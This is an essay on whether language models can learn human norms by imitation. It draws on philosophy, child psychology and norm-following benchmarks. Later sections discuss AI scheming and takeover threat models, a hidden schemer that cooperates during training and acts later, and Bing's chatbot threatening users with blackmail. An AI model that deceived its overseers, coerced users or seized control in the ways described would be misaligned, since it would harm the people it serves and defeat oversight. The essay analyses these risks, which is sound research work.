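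Human writing is full of people complaining about broken norms, apologising, making excuses and explaining why a friend behaved badly. Excuses are especially informative. A man who writes "Sorry I missed your party, my car broke down" has broken a promise, and a tally of kept and broken promises would count this as evidence against the norm. But by apologising he treats the promise as binding, and his excuse shows what sort of obstacle people accept as a reason for breaking one. A learner that uses such remarks can learn a norm even where most people break it.

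Hume complained in the *Treatise* that writers on morality move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. A body of training text is a record of what is the case, namely that certain people wrote certain words. No "ought" follows from that, so it can seem that a system trained only on text could never learn one.

Hume argued that an "ought" can't be deduced from facts alone, but learning need not be deduction. A child notices that the other children queued and that her mother frowned when she didn't. From these facts she comes to believe that pushing in is wrong, without having proved it. A model's training text also contains many "oughts", so the model doesn't have to derive them.

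The objection is still partly right. A model might learn only that people in a certain place blame men who wear hats in church, which is what the anthropologist in the earlier example knows. And the popularity of the norms it learned is a poor reason to think they are the right ones. Hume's gap is a much bigger problem for justifying learned norms than for the idea that a machine could learn them.

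### Many rules fit the same record

Even a learner that is ready to take over other people's norms has to work out what those norms are. Saul Kripke showed how hard this is with an example from arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, "quus":

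x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All her past answers fit both functions. With either one, 20 and 30 make 50, and 56 and 56 make 112. The functions differ only for larger numbers, such as 68 and 57, where plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. She might reply that she was following a method, such as counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can ask whether by "count" she meant something that matches counting only for small heaps. She might also reply that she was always disposed to answer 125. But people are also disposed to make mistakes, so this tells us what she would answer, not what makes 125 the answer she *ought* to give.

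Kripke's sceptic concludes that there was never any fact about which rule she was following. One can reject this conclusion and still have the practical problem that any finite set of examples fits countless rules, which disagree about new cases. Suppose a learner has this record of promises:

- Ana promised to return a neighbour's bicycle by Friday, and did. The neighbour thanked her.
- Ben promised to help a friend move house but stayed in to watch football. The friend was furious.
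- Chloe promised to meet her brother for lunch but drove an injured cyclist to hospital instead. Her brother told her she had done the right thing.
- Dev promised to lend a colleague his car but refused when she turned up drunk. She thanked him the next day.

The record fits more than one rule about promises. Most readers would conclude from it that people should keep their promises unless somebody would come to serious harm. A rule that has the same exception but covers only promises less than 57 days old fits equally well, and so does a rule that covers only promises whose breach the other person would notice. Suppose a woman, alone with a dying friend, promises him that she will burn his diaries unread. Under the first rule she must do so, but under the last she may read them first, because he won't be alive to notice.

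The rule about 57 days is as silly as quus, but some people live by the rule about being noticed. This second rule is hardly more complicated than the ordinary one, and much of the evidence fits it, because people can only blame others for what they find out. The refrigerator company's agent might learn such a rule about secrets. It would then behave well whenever the sick customer could discover a leak, and otherwise tell everything to the man waiting for his order. Novels and confessions contain blame for things nobody else saw, so they help to exclude such rules.

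### What could narrow the choice

One reply is that human learners face the same problem. This rebuts any general argument that machines can't learn norms from finite examples, because the same argument would imply that no child has ever learned to add. It doesn't show that machines do learn norms, since people may have help that machines lack.

Part of that help may be a shared preference for simple rules. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis argued in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) that neural networks have a similar preference. But which rule is simpler depends on the concepts one starts with. People have words for promising and betraying but none for promises less than 57 days old, so a model trained on their writing learns many of their categories along with their vocabulary. A preference for simplicity is less useful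 for excluding the rule about being noticed, because people have plenty of words for that.

The answer Kripke found in Wittgenstein is that a community corrects its members. On this view, we count someone as adding when her answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct her when she disagrees. But pretraining corrects a model only for failing to predict what people wrote, even when what they wrote was a lie. To learn a norm as the child in the queue does, a model would have to learn from how others react to conduct.

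*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn norms from examples. Each model controlled a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar place, drawn as a grid and populated by scripted characters. A hidden norm applied to everyone. The experimenters made up 50 arbitrary norms, such as queueing in a zigzag, so that no model could recall them from training. A character who broke the norm could still finish its errand, but a red cross marked the character for one step. After 200 steps, the experimenters stopped the model from revising its written statement of the norm and gave it new errands on which the shortest route always broke the norm.

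The best of the seven models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, completed its errand without violating a norm in 55.3 per cent of trials, and did almost as well in new places. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44 per cent of trials, but in 90.7 per cent when the experimenters told it the norm, so its main difficulty was learning it. The human score of 88 per cent is based on the best performance on each norm, so an average person would presumably do worse.

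Another experiment tested whether a model could tell a norm from a habit. It used eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other characters an extra habit that nobody punished. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, although its performance slipped on two of the eight. It seems able to draw Hart's distinction, at least when a red cross marks the difference.

The models learned much less from others' experience than from their own. Their beliefs about the norm improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw someone else punished, and hardly at all after they saw others behave properly. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that it must not move within six squares of a character from another group. It observed 173 such moves, none of them punished, and kept the belief until it incurred a penalty itself. Those moves had already refuted the rule,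 so the error was not due to a subtle rival rule that fit the same evidence. Extra training of a small model raised its success on new norms from 0 to 13.7 per cent but made it hardly more responsive to what others did.

Models can therefore use correction by a community, but mainly when the mistake is their own. The experiment also does not show what they learn from it. A newcomer that avoids red crosses might behave the same way whether it had learned the norm or only treated the crosses as a penalty for taking a shortcut, as a driver might treat parking fines.

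### Virtue without a rulebook

The promise example relies on the assumption that the right norm can be written down as a rule. John McDowell rejected this assumption in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He argued that a kind person reliably sees what a situation requires of her, and that no set of principles captures what she sees. However carefully someone drafted the principles, applying them mechanically would eventually give an answer that struck her as wrong. Following Wittgenstein, McDowell thought it a prejudice to suppose that consistent judgment must come from a formula. Even people who continue a number series in the same way depend on a shared sense of what counts as continuing in the same way.

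McDowell's argument is strong against programming ethics as a list of rules, but nobody writes such a list for a learned system. He denied that anyone could state principles that an outsider could apply without sharing a kind person's outlook. The billions of adjustable numbers in a trained network are not a statement of principles, even though the network computes every answer mechanically and could be called a very long rulebook. If his claim did exclude every mechanical process, it might exclude human brains too. So the argument leaves open the possibility that learned systems could acquire something like a kind person's sensitivity. Whether they have acquired it depends on how they handle cases unlike their examples.

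Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, was an early test of whether norms can be learned from examples. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes how it was trained on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations by crowdworkers. Its verdicts changed sensibly with small changes in wording. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. On new examples from the same collection, its judgments matched the crowdworkers' 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3 without this training.

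A later journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), explained why the researchers had used examples. Rules such as "it is wrong to lie" and "it is wrong to hurt your loved ones" conflict, and AI systems have trouble applying abstract rules to complicated situations. Choosing the rules would also have required the researchers to rely more on their own values. Trained on only a thousandth of the examples, Delphi still scored 86.9 per cent.

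Members of the public soon got Delphi to make racist, sexist and even pro-genocidal pronouncements. It also handled large sums of money badly. According to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending 15 million dollars on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay, and as wasteful only at 15 billion. Presumably few crowdworkers had judged spending on that scale, so Delphi had to extrapolate from the cases they did judge, and few of them would have recognised the results as consistent with their judgments.

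In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat, Blix and colleagues objected to the whole Delphi project. They argued that Delphi could at best mimic the people who supplied its judgments, and that these people were mostly white Americans. They also argued that an average of opinions could not replace ethics, which people work out through argument and dissent. Finally, they accused the project of moving from describing moral judgments to prescribing them. Delphi's makers called it a descriptive model, but a system that answers "it's wrong" to a question about stealing is making a moral judgment.

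The strongest of these objections is that description slides into prescription, which was also Hume's complaint. In the 2025 article, Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as predicting the judgments of US participants, decline to endorse those judgments, and propose adding top-down principles of justice to correct shared prejudices. The objection about mimicry is weaker. Children also begin by copying the people around them, so the important question is whether a learner can ever depart from what it copied.

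### How people learn norms

Aristotle says in book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. But it seems that someone would already have to be just to do just acts. Aristotle replies that a person can write something grammatical by chance or because somebody told him what to write, but he is a grammarian only if he writes it from his own knowledge of grammar. In the same way, someone acts as a just person does only if he knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake and acts from a settled character. A model may likewise write a tactful email without meeting these conditions.

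Myles Burnyeat argued in *Aristotle on Learning to Be Good* (1980) that, for Aristotle, a child first learns "the that", for example that sharing this cake is generous and that hiding it is shameful. Only someone who has learned a good deal of this can later understand "the because", the reasons why. By doing generous things under guidance, the child comes to enjoy them and to see for himself what is good about them. A language model is trained on an enormous number of statements of both kinds, all from other people's lives. If Aristotle is right on Burnyeat's reading, the model has missed the practice that connects them.

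Experiments confirm that imitation plays a large part in how children learn norms. Horner and Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, and included some useless steps. When the box was transparent, so that the steps were visibly useless, the chimpanzees tended to skip them, but the children kept copying them. Psychologists call this over-imitation. One explanation is that children think the useless steps are part of how the task should be done. Consistent with this, *Over-imitating preschoolers believe unnecessary actions are normative* (Kenward, 2012) found that children protested when a puppet left out such a step.

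Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) tested this attitude more directly in *The Sources of Normativity*. An adult taught two- and three-year-olds a simple game, then a puppet joined in and broke the rules. In a control condition, the puppet made the same movement in a context where it wasn't a mistake. Children of both ages objected, criticised or tried to teach the puppet more often when the move was a mistake, and the three-year-olds did so more explicitly. The movement was the same in both conditions, so a regularity in movements can't explain the difference. The children also had nothing to gain from correcting the puppet.

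Children are a little too ready to infer what people should do from what one person does. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) found that three-year-olds who had watched an adult do something once, with no hint that it was required, protested when a puppet did it differently. The models in the *NormGym* experiment, by contrast, learned almost nothing from watching others behave properly.

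Yet children don't treat all norms alike. Elliot Turiel and other psychologists asked them whether an act would still be wrong if there were no rule against it. In *Preschool Children's Conceptions of Moral and Social Rules*, Smetana (1981) found that even preschoolers were more likely to say yes for moral violations, such as hitting, than for conventional ones, such as sitting in the wrong place at story time. Older children typically explain that hitting is different because it hurts. But the distinction isn't always this clear. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) found that adults were more willing to accept the whipping of a sailor if it happened three centuries ago than if it happened recently, although it would have hurt just as much.

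The Delphi researchers cited doubts about separating morality from convention when they put both kinds of judgment into one collection. Talat and colleagues point out that Delphi's outputs labeled drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad" and included advice that Mormons not drink coffee, which mixes medical advice and religious rules with morality. Even if the boundaries are blurred, someone who can't say which acts would still be wrong without a rule doesn't fully understand why people have the rule. A language model can easily answer that hitting would be wrong even without a rule, because psychologists have published that answer many times. A fair test would therefore need acts and communities that nobody has written about.

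People therefore acquire norms partly by imitation, but they also learn in other ways. They live with the results of what they do, and parents and friends correct them in person and give reasons. They join in games and chores and hold other people to the rules. They also know from experience what it is like when someone hits them or breaks a promise to them. In pretraining, a language model gets people's written accounts of all this. Later training adds corrections to its own answers.

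### What models know about everyday norms

Even so, the written accounts contain a great deal about norms. For *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. They had 555 Americans each rate 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each scenario. Its estimates explained 89 per cent of the variation in the averages and were closer to them than any single participant's ratings. Three later models did better than at least 96 per cent of participants.

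This comparison favours the models, because they were predicting an average while the participants were giving their own opinions. A man who sincerely thinks that people should be free to sing on the bus counts as inaccurate if his rating differs from the average, even though he has not misjudged anything. Strimling and colleagues answer that such ratings are largely estimates of a shared standard, but concede that a fairer study would ask people to predict the average too. Even so, it is remarkable how much a system can learn about everyday norms, such as when it is appropriate to whistle, without having experienced any social situation.

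The models also tended to make the same mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, while people rated it at 6.43, perhaps because the human raters were thinking of hymns and scripture. All four models rated kissing at the cinema as more acceptable than people did, which may reflect how often it happens in fiction. These explanations are guesses, but they are consistent with the models having learned about situations only from descriptions, which seldom include what people find too ordinary to mention.

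A study of other countries supports this. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with ratings by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. On average, the models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. They were also poor at identifying which societies found a given behaviour more acceptable, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33. They did best on kissing and flirting, and badly on talking and reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this is because people write more explicitly about vulgar behaviour. They can't tell whether the models lack information about the less vulgar behaviours or whether the questions failed to bring it out. Asking in local languages helped only modestly.

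Models looked much weaker when they had to judge scenes rather than sentences. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions based on videos filmed from the point of view of the person wearing the camera. In one, a hiking companion is stuck in mud, and the wearer can step in to help or get to dry ground first. The model had to choose the most appropriate next action and the best justification for it. The best model got both right 53.7 per cent of the time, while people did so 92.4 per cent of the time. Always choosing the same option would have scored 25.3 per cent. Rezaei and colleagues attributed more than 70 per cent of the errors to reasoning about norms and less than a quarter to misperceiving the scene.

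Part of this gap may come from the test's official answers. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people review these answers, and the reviewers often disagreed with them, mainly because they neglected safety or coordination. In a scene with a lawnmower, for example, the official answer was about clearing up afterwards. In the paper's own annotations of clips, two annotators agreed fairly well on which actions would be reasonable (0.81) but less on which one to choose (0.61). A test with a single right answer therefore counts some defensible choices as mistakes. For this reason, the researchers asked twelve models to propose actions and support them with visible facts and reasons. The models often found plausible actions and relevant facts but had trouble matching each action with the facts that supported it.

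Newer models still often fail to follow norms that nobody mentions. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro errands in 550 simulated scenes. Each errand could be done with or without breaking a norm, for instance by walking straight across the road or by using a crosswalk. The models reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 per cent. Naming the general kind of norm, such as traffic rules, raised the second figure to 43.9 per cent, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8 per cent. Some of the norms are debatable, such as one that requires washing used dishes.

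Difficulty with vision explains only part of the contrast with the survey results. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu asked models directly about five norms. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was right 98.75 per cent of the time from text and 92.5 per cent from images, a much smaller difference than the gap in *EgoNormia*. A survey question such as "how appropriate is it to argue in church?" already specifies the behaviour and setting that matter. In a video or a simulated street, the model has to pick them out itself from everything else in view.

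Further trials with Gemini 3 Pro support this explanation. On its own, it followed the norm 21.6 per cent of the time. When Zhao and colleagues gave it five general norms retrieved from a large database, the figure rose only to 24.5 per cent. With a short description of the relevant objects and people, written by a person and mentioning no norm, it rose to 67.1 per cent, nearly as high as when they stated the rule. Having a description in words doesn't by itself explain the improvement, since in *EgoNormia* GPT-4o scored 21 per cent with a detailed description of the scene written by another model and 39.8 per cent with the video. The person who wrote Gemini's description already knew which details mattered, and picking those out is much of what McDowell thought a kind person does without a rule.

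## What training by imitation rewards

Pretraining doesn't separately score a model on noticing what matters in a situation, so whether the model learns norms this way depends on what it takes to predict people's words well.

### Forecasting a moral judgment

Language models process text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe pretraining as minimising the error in a model's predictions of the next token. The usual measure of this error is the cross-entropy loss:

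L = −(1/N) × Σ ln q(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), summed over the N positions in the training text

- w₁ … wₙ is the text up to some position, and wₙ₊₁ is the token the writer actually used next.
- q is the probability that the model gave to that token.
- ln is the natural logarithm. A model that was certain of the right token loses nothing at that position, and the loss grows without limit as the probability it gave approaches zero.

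Suppose the training text contains many discussions of a father who secretly read his teenage daughter's diary because he was worried about her. Of the writers, 80 per cent condemn him and 20 per cent excuse him, and nothing earlier in the text shows which kind of writer is speaking. To keep the sums simple, treat each verdict as a single token. If the model gives probability q to "condemn", its average loss is −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q):

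| Probability given to "condemn" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 |

The loss is smallest when the model gives condemnation a probability of exactly 0.8. A model that is almost certain of condemnation does worse than one that gives each answer 50%, because its loss is so large whenever a writer excuses him. The 80/20 split predicts what people will write, without endorsing it. The ideal predictor would give the same figures whether the majority was right or wrong about the father, but different figures for a forum of frightened parents where most people excused him. Such a model has learned who condemns what, and where, but the loss has no term for what the model itself should think of the father.

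To produce a reply, a program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Operators usually adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 it squares them:

- condemn: 0.8² = 0.64, and 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94
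- excuse: 0.2² = 0.04, and 0.04 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.06

About 94 out of 100 replies from the same network now condemn the father, up from 80, and all of them do as the temperature approaches zero, although the network has learned nothing new about him. A model's apparent moral conviction can therefore come partly from a setting that somebody chose for other reasons. A low temperature can make a model more reliable than its typical source where most writers are right and the rest make scattered mistakes, but it makes the model less reliable where the majority is wrong. If 5 per cent of the writers in a slave-owning society condemned slavery, only about 0.3 per cent of the model's verdicts would condemn it at a temperature of 0.5.

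The forecasts can also change what later models forecast. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* describes a hypothetical model that finds a good way to explain a formula. Its users repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, and the next model trains on those. Verdicts could spread in the same way. If a tenth of the next collection of verdicts on the father came from a model running at a temperature of 0.5, the share of condemnations would rise from 80 to about 81.4 per cent, even if nobody had changed their mind.

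### The copycat

Developers were training machines by imitation long before chatbots. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, noted that object-recognition systems copy the people who label the pictures and translation systems copy translators. He worried less that such methods would become dangerous than that they might stop working as tasks got harder.

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do in its position and does that. Its great attraction is that it never does anything the user wouldn't do. If the user wouldn't plot to take over the world, neither will the copycat, and a discreet user would get a discreet agent without having to explain discretion to it. The user may be bad at the task, but Christiano thinks this is manageable because the copycat could imitate a person who has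 help from another AI. His more serious objection is that no realistic machine can copy a person exactly, and it is unclear which imperfect copy would be best.

His example is a robot learning to stack blocks by imitating a person. The person succeeds 95 per cent of the time, in about 3 seconds, and the pile collapses the other 5 per cent. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds. It can fail in almost exactly the way the person does.

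| | Quick success | Slow success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Robot that always fails | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot that always succeeds slowly | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(A ‖ B) = Σ A(x) × ln(A(x) / B(x)), summed over every outcome x

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the divergence is zero only if A and B are identical. The order of A and B matters. If the robot always fails, the divergence from the robot to the person is 1 × ln(1 / 0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. If the robot succeeds slowly even once in a thousand attempts, the divergence is infinite, because the formula then divides by the zero probability that the person does so. The best imitator by this measure therefore knocks the blocks over every time, although anyone would want it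 to succeed slowly, which the person never demonstrates.

Pretraining measures the divergence in the other direction. The average cross-entropy loss equals KL(people ‖ model) plus the unpredictability of the human text itself, which no training can change. Both robots score infinitely badly on this measure, because neither ever produces the quick success that the person produces 95 per cent of the time, so the robot that stacks the blocks ranks no higher than the one that drops them.

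Unlike the robot, a language model can type any sentence that a person can type, and it avoids the infinities because it gives every token at least a little probability. The example still undermines the promise that an imitator never does what its user wouldn't do, though it doesn't show that language models will tend to fail on purpose. Pretraining penalizes a model severely for ruling out things that people write, but only mildly for allowing things that they would never write. If a model gives 5 per cent of its probability to replies no person would send and divides the rest in the same proportions as people do, its loss is only −ln 0.95, or about 0.05 nats, higher per reply than a perfect imitator's.

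A model's ability to type any sentence also creates a problem that the robot doesn't have. When an employee of the refrigerator company writes "I've checked with the warehouse, and yours will ship on Tuesday", she has usually checked. A model can write the same sentence without checking. Scored only as text, its imitation is perfect, but it has given the customer a false assurance.

The failing robot's problem also arises in ethics. Suppose a doctor gives bad news in person 95 per cent of the time, but sends the patient a two-line message when she is rushed. A system that can only send messages comes closest to her, measured from the system to the doctor, by sending the two lines to everyone. A long, gentle message with an offer to talk would be much truer to what she is trying to do for her patients, but she has never sent one, so a system that did would be infinitely far from her by this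 measure. To do better, the system has to work out what she was trying to do. Christiano similarly considers it sensible to fall back on maximising something, such as a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour, but he also wants to keep trying to repair imitation because maximising has its own dangers.

Developers often combine the two. In post-training they reward a model for good results and subtract a penalty for straying from the imitator it started as, this time measuring from the model to the imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) explains why the penalty may be a weak restraint, amounting to the rule "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do." A limited number of examples leaves it uncertain how a person would act in a new situation, so an imitator trained on them gives some probability to actions the person would never take.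 If it gives such an action a 1 per cent chance, the penalty for taking it is at most ln 100, about 4.6 nats, and a large enough reward outweighs that.

As a remedy, it proposes a pessimistic imitator, which gives low probability to anything that some plausible account of the person makes unlikely. The imitator therefore avoids anything the person *might* never do. This is much closer to how a conscientious new employee treats an odd request. The drawback, which the employee shares, is that the imitator may have nothing it can safely do and then has to ask somebody for help.

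### Predicting a kind person and being one

Some writers think "imitation" is the wrong word for what pretraining rewards. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that predicting people is much harder than being like them. For example, the internet probably contains a list of numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to make it. Whoever wrote the list could start with the primes and multiply them, but a system predicting the list sees the product first and has to factor it. Similarly, a writer can spend an hour on a rap verse that the model must predict one token at a time. People also make mistakes without effort, but a system has to model them to predict which mistakes they will make.

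Yudkowsky compares such a system to an actress who knows you so well that she can play you, including your errors. Her performance doesn't show that she is as error-prone as you are. He concludes that it would be surprising if systems that solved this harder problem ended up thinking as people do. The comparison also applies to ethics. To play a kind woman convincingly, an actress has to know what a kind woman would notice and say, but she may be unkind herself.

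Several commenters objected that the post's title doesn't follow from its argument. The post gives good reasons to think that pretraining sets a prediction task, and that this task keeps getting harder beyond the human level. But the title is a claim about what the trained systems *are*. A student graded entirely by exams has the task of passing them, but she may finish the course loving the subject, hating it or merely good at exams. One commenter added that later training methods had made the question about a purely predictive system of little practical importance.

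The objection is correct, and it counts against confident conclusions on either side. Learning by predicting kind people doesn't make a model kind, but it doesn't give the model a separate self behind its behavior either. An actress has such a self because she existed before she took the part, but nothing in the prediction task requires a model to have one.

Shanahan and colleagues keep the comparison with acting but don't assume there is an actor behind the role. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game settles on an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot told to do the same generates answers consistent with its earlier ones, without having settled on an object. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then has the chatbot regenerate its last reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

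They think the same is true of character. The model starts a conversation with a range of characters that fit the text so far, and each exchange narrows the range. They distinguish the simulator, which is the network and the program that draws tokens from it, from the "simulacra", which are the characters it produces. They conclude that only the characters can be generous or vindictive, and that with these systems it is "role-play all the way down".

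On this account, a model's norms belong to whichever character it is playing, and the conversation can change the character. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in 2023, threatened some users with blackmail and told others it loved them. The training text is full of rejected lovers and of computers that turn on people to save themselves, and the right conversation can bring out any of these characters. Shanahan and colleagues therefore don't think Bing's behavior revealed what the machine was really like.

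They don't find this very reassuring. If a model can send emails or use a bank account, its role-played actions have real consequences. If it steals a customer's savings while playing a thief, the customer still loses the money.

There are three reasons to be cautious about this picture. First, the paper acknowledges that a program can easily make a chatbot commit itself in twenty questions by letting it write down an object where the player can't see it, and many current models do write out private reasoning before they answer. Second, the paper's argument is about models fresh from pretraining, and it says it is unclear how well the distinction between simulator and character survives later training, which pushes the model towards a single persona. Third, the commenters' objection to Yudkowsky applies here too, since the fact that a network produces text one token at a time doesn't prove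 that no lasting preference could form in it.

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue by Zack Davis, tests the actress analogy. Doomimir, the pessimist, says that being able to predict the conversation in a bar doesn't make you drunk. Simplicia, the optimist, asks why the same reasoning wouldn't show that a network can predict the answers to sums without doing arithmetic. Researchers have looked inside small networks trained on clock arithmetic, in which 10 + 5 = 3, and found that they predict the answers by working them out. The networks place the numbers around a circle and combine their positions much as one would count around a clock face, and this method also works for sums outside their training data.

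Doomimir answers that arithmetic consists only of knowledge, whereas being drunk would interfere with predicting drunks, and he thinks being nice would interfere too. A model needs a representation of a nice person to predict one, but he sees no reason for that representation to take control of the whole system, just as your beliefs about what your boss wants don't take control of your brain. Simplicia replies that this assumes an agent who existed beforehand and *has* the model of a nice person, while in a language model there is only the model.

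Kindness seems to be partly a skill and partly a disposition. Seeing that a remark would humiliate somebody, or finding words that comfort her, is a skill, and a system that reliably predicts tactful people has to exercise that skill or something equivalent to it. But a kind person also gives weight to other people's feelings whoever she is dealing with, and pretraining discourages that constancy. A network that couldn't stop being kind would give low probability to the next line of a blackmail letter, which would increase its loss. The objective favours kindness that switches on in a condolence letter and off in a ransom note. Doomimir is therefore right that unconditional niceness would interfere with prediction, at least in pretraining, but it doesn't follow that a hidden agent with other plans does the switching.

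He also argues that a system's good behaviour in small matters might not be evidence that it will behave well in large ones, just as a con man may return the five dollars you lent him so that you will lend him more. Simplicia agrees that deliberate deception could become a problem, but asks what the actress analogy predicts about present systems if it makes no difference to their behaviour.

### Would an imitator inherit human restraint?

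Most people pursue their goals within limits they rarely mention. A charity director wants donations, but she stops work to go home for dinner, and it would never occur to her to steal from donors. If a machine trained to imitate people learned these limits along with their goals, imitation would be a fairly safe way to build capable machines.

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger argues that because human decisions come partly from planning, a system that learns to imitate them well will probably learn some approximation of that planning. The approximation won't be exact, so the system might contain a planner whose aims differ from those of the people it copied, and that could be dangerous. For instance, a person may look only a few years ahead or be satisfied once she has enough of something, while the system learns to plan without those limits. Krueger is very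 uncertain how much this matters. The errors might be harmless, and designers might be able to choose kinds of model that don't plan.

Cohen and Hutter reply in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. They argue that a system that seized control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so a very advanced imitator should be less likely to do this than a crude one.

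They think Krueger's argument depends on two different ideas of competence. People plan in a sensible, slightly lazy way. Even their most thorough work, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper, is nothing like taking over the world to make sure the paper succeeds, and an imitator able to take over the world could surely tell the difference. In a few contexts, all the recorded human actions may happen to have been the best possible ones. But a predictor has to fit the whole record, and a theory that treated people as perfect optimisers in only those contexts would be clumsy.

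Cohen and Hutter also discuss several stories in which a part of the imitator takes over the rest:

- **A planner inside the imitator.** Anything that can simulate human planning must contain some ability to plan. But a planning routine only hands a plan to the rest of the program. If the plan is to buy computers by sending certain emails, no computers arrive until something sends the emails.
- **A schemer that waits.** A part with its own aims might cooperate during training in order to act later. During training, its only useful job would be to approve whatever the imitating part produced. Cohen and Hutter say that a rock could do this job, so training should tend to replace the schemer with something simpler. They concede that this isn't a knockdown argument, because it depends on how the network is built.
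- **A villain in a story.** A model might continue its text as a tale about an AI that conquers the world. But the human author whom it is imitating doesn't know how to conquer the world, so the tale won't contain a plan that works.

The reply about the villain supports only the conclusion that an imitator is unlikely to exterminate humanity. The imitator could still have ordinary vices. No author can conquer the world, but many know how to defraud a pensioner, and a faithful imitation of one of them could do it. A perfect imitator of people would gossip, flatter and cheat about as often as people do.

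The simple argument also has a weakness. Perhaps nobody has gained total control over humanity because nobody has had the chance. An AI that ran in a hundred thousand copies and worked through the night would be in a position no person has ever been in, so it would have no human record of that position to imitate. The reassurance would then depend on the other premise, that few people would accept extinction. I think that premise is plausible, but it concerns what people would want, which observed behaviour can't directly confirm.

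For situations that people write about, Cohen and Hutter's argument is stronger than Krueger's. Human writing is full of people stopping when they have enough, and of people telling others that they have gone too far. Krueger's worry is strongest for situations that nobody has written about, where the record doesn't show which limits still apply. Cohen and Hutter limit their claim to imitation. They consider agents trained by reinforcement learning to plan over the long term a real threat to human existence, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also stresses this contrast. Today's leading models are trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning, so the argument is more reassuring about pretraining than about the finished models.

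### Values and mistakes

The doctor's imitator needed to know what she was trying to do for her patients. It might seem that enough observation would reveal this, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't. They represent a person in two parts:

- R, the reward function, gives a number to each action in each situation and stands for what the person values.
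- p, the planner, turns those values into conduct. It includes all the person's skill, bias, forgetfulness and bad judgment.

A person's planner p and values R together produce the policy π, written p(R) = π, which is what the person does in every possible situation. Anyone who knew π completely could predict everything the person would do. The theorem is that for any policy π and any values R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be a planner that produces π no matter what values it is given.

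A man who knows about the sick customer's illness and tells nobody fits both of these descriptions:

wants the secret kept + always does what best serves his wants = says nothing

wants the secret told + always does what worst serves his wants = says nothing

No observation of the man refutes the second description, though nobody would take it seriously. In general, reversing both the values and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. More realistic cases are harder to dismiss. Suppose the man keeps secrets when sober and tells them when drunk. Perhaps he values discretion and drinking impairs his judgment, or perhaps he enjoys gossip and only fear restrains him when he is sober.

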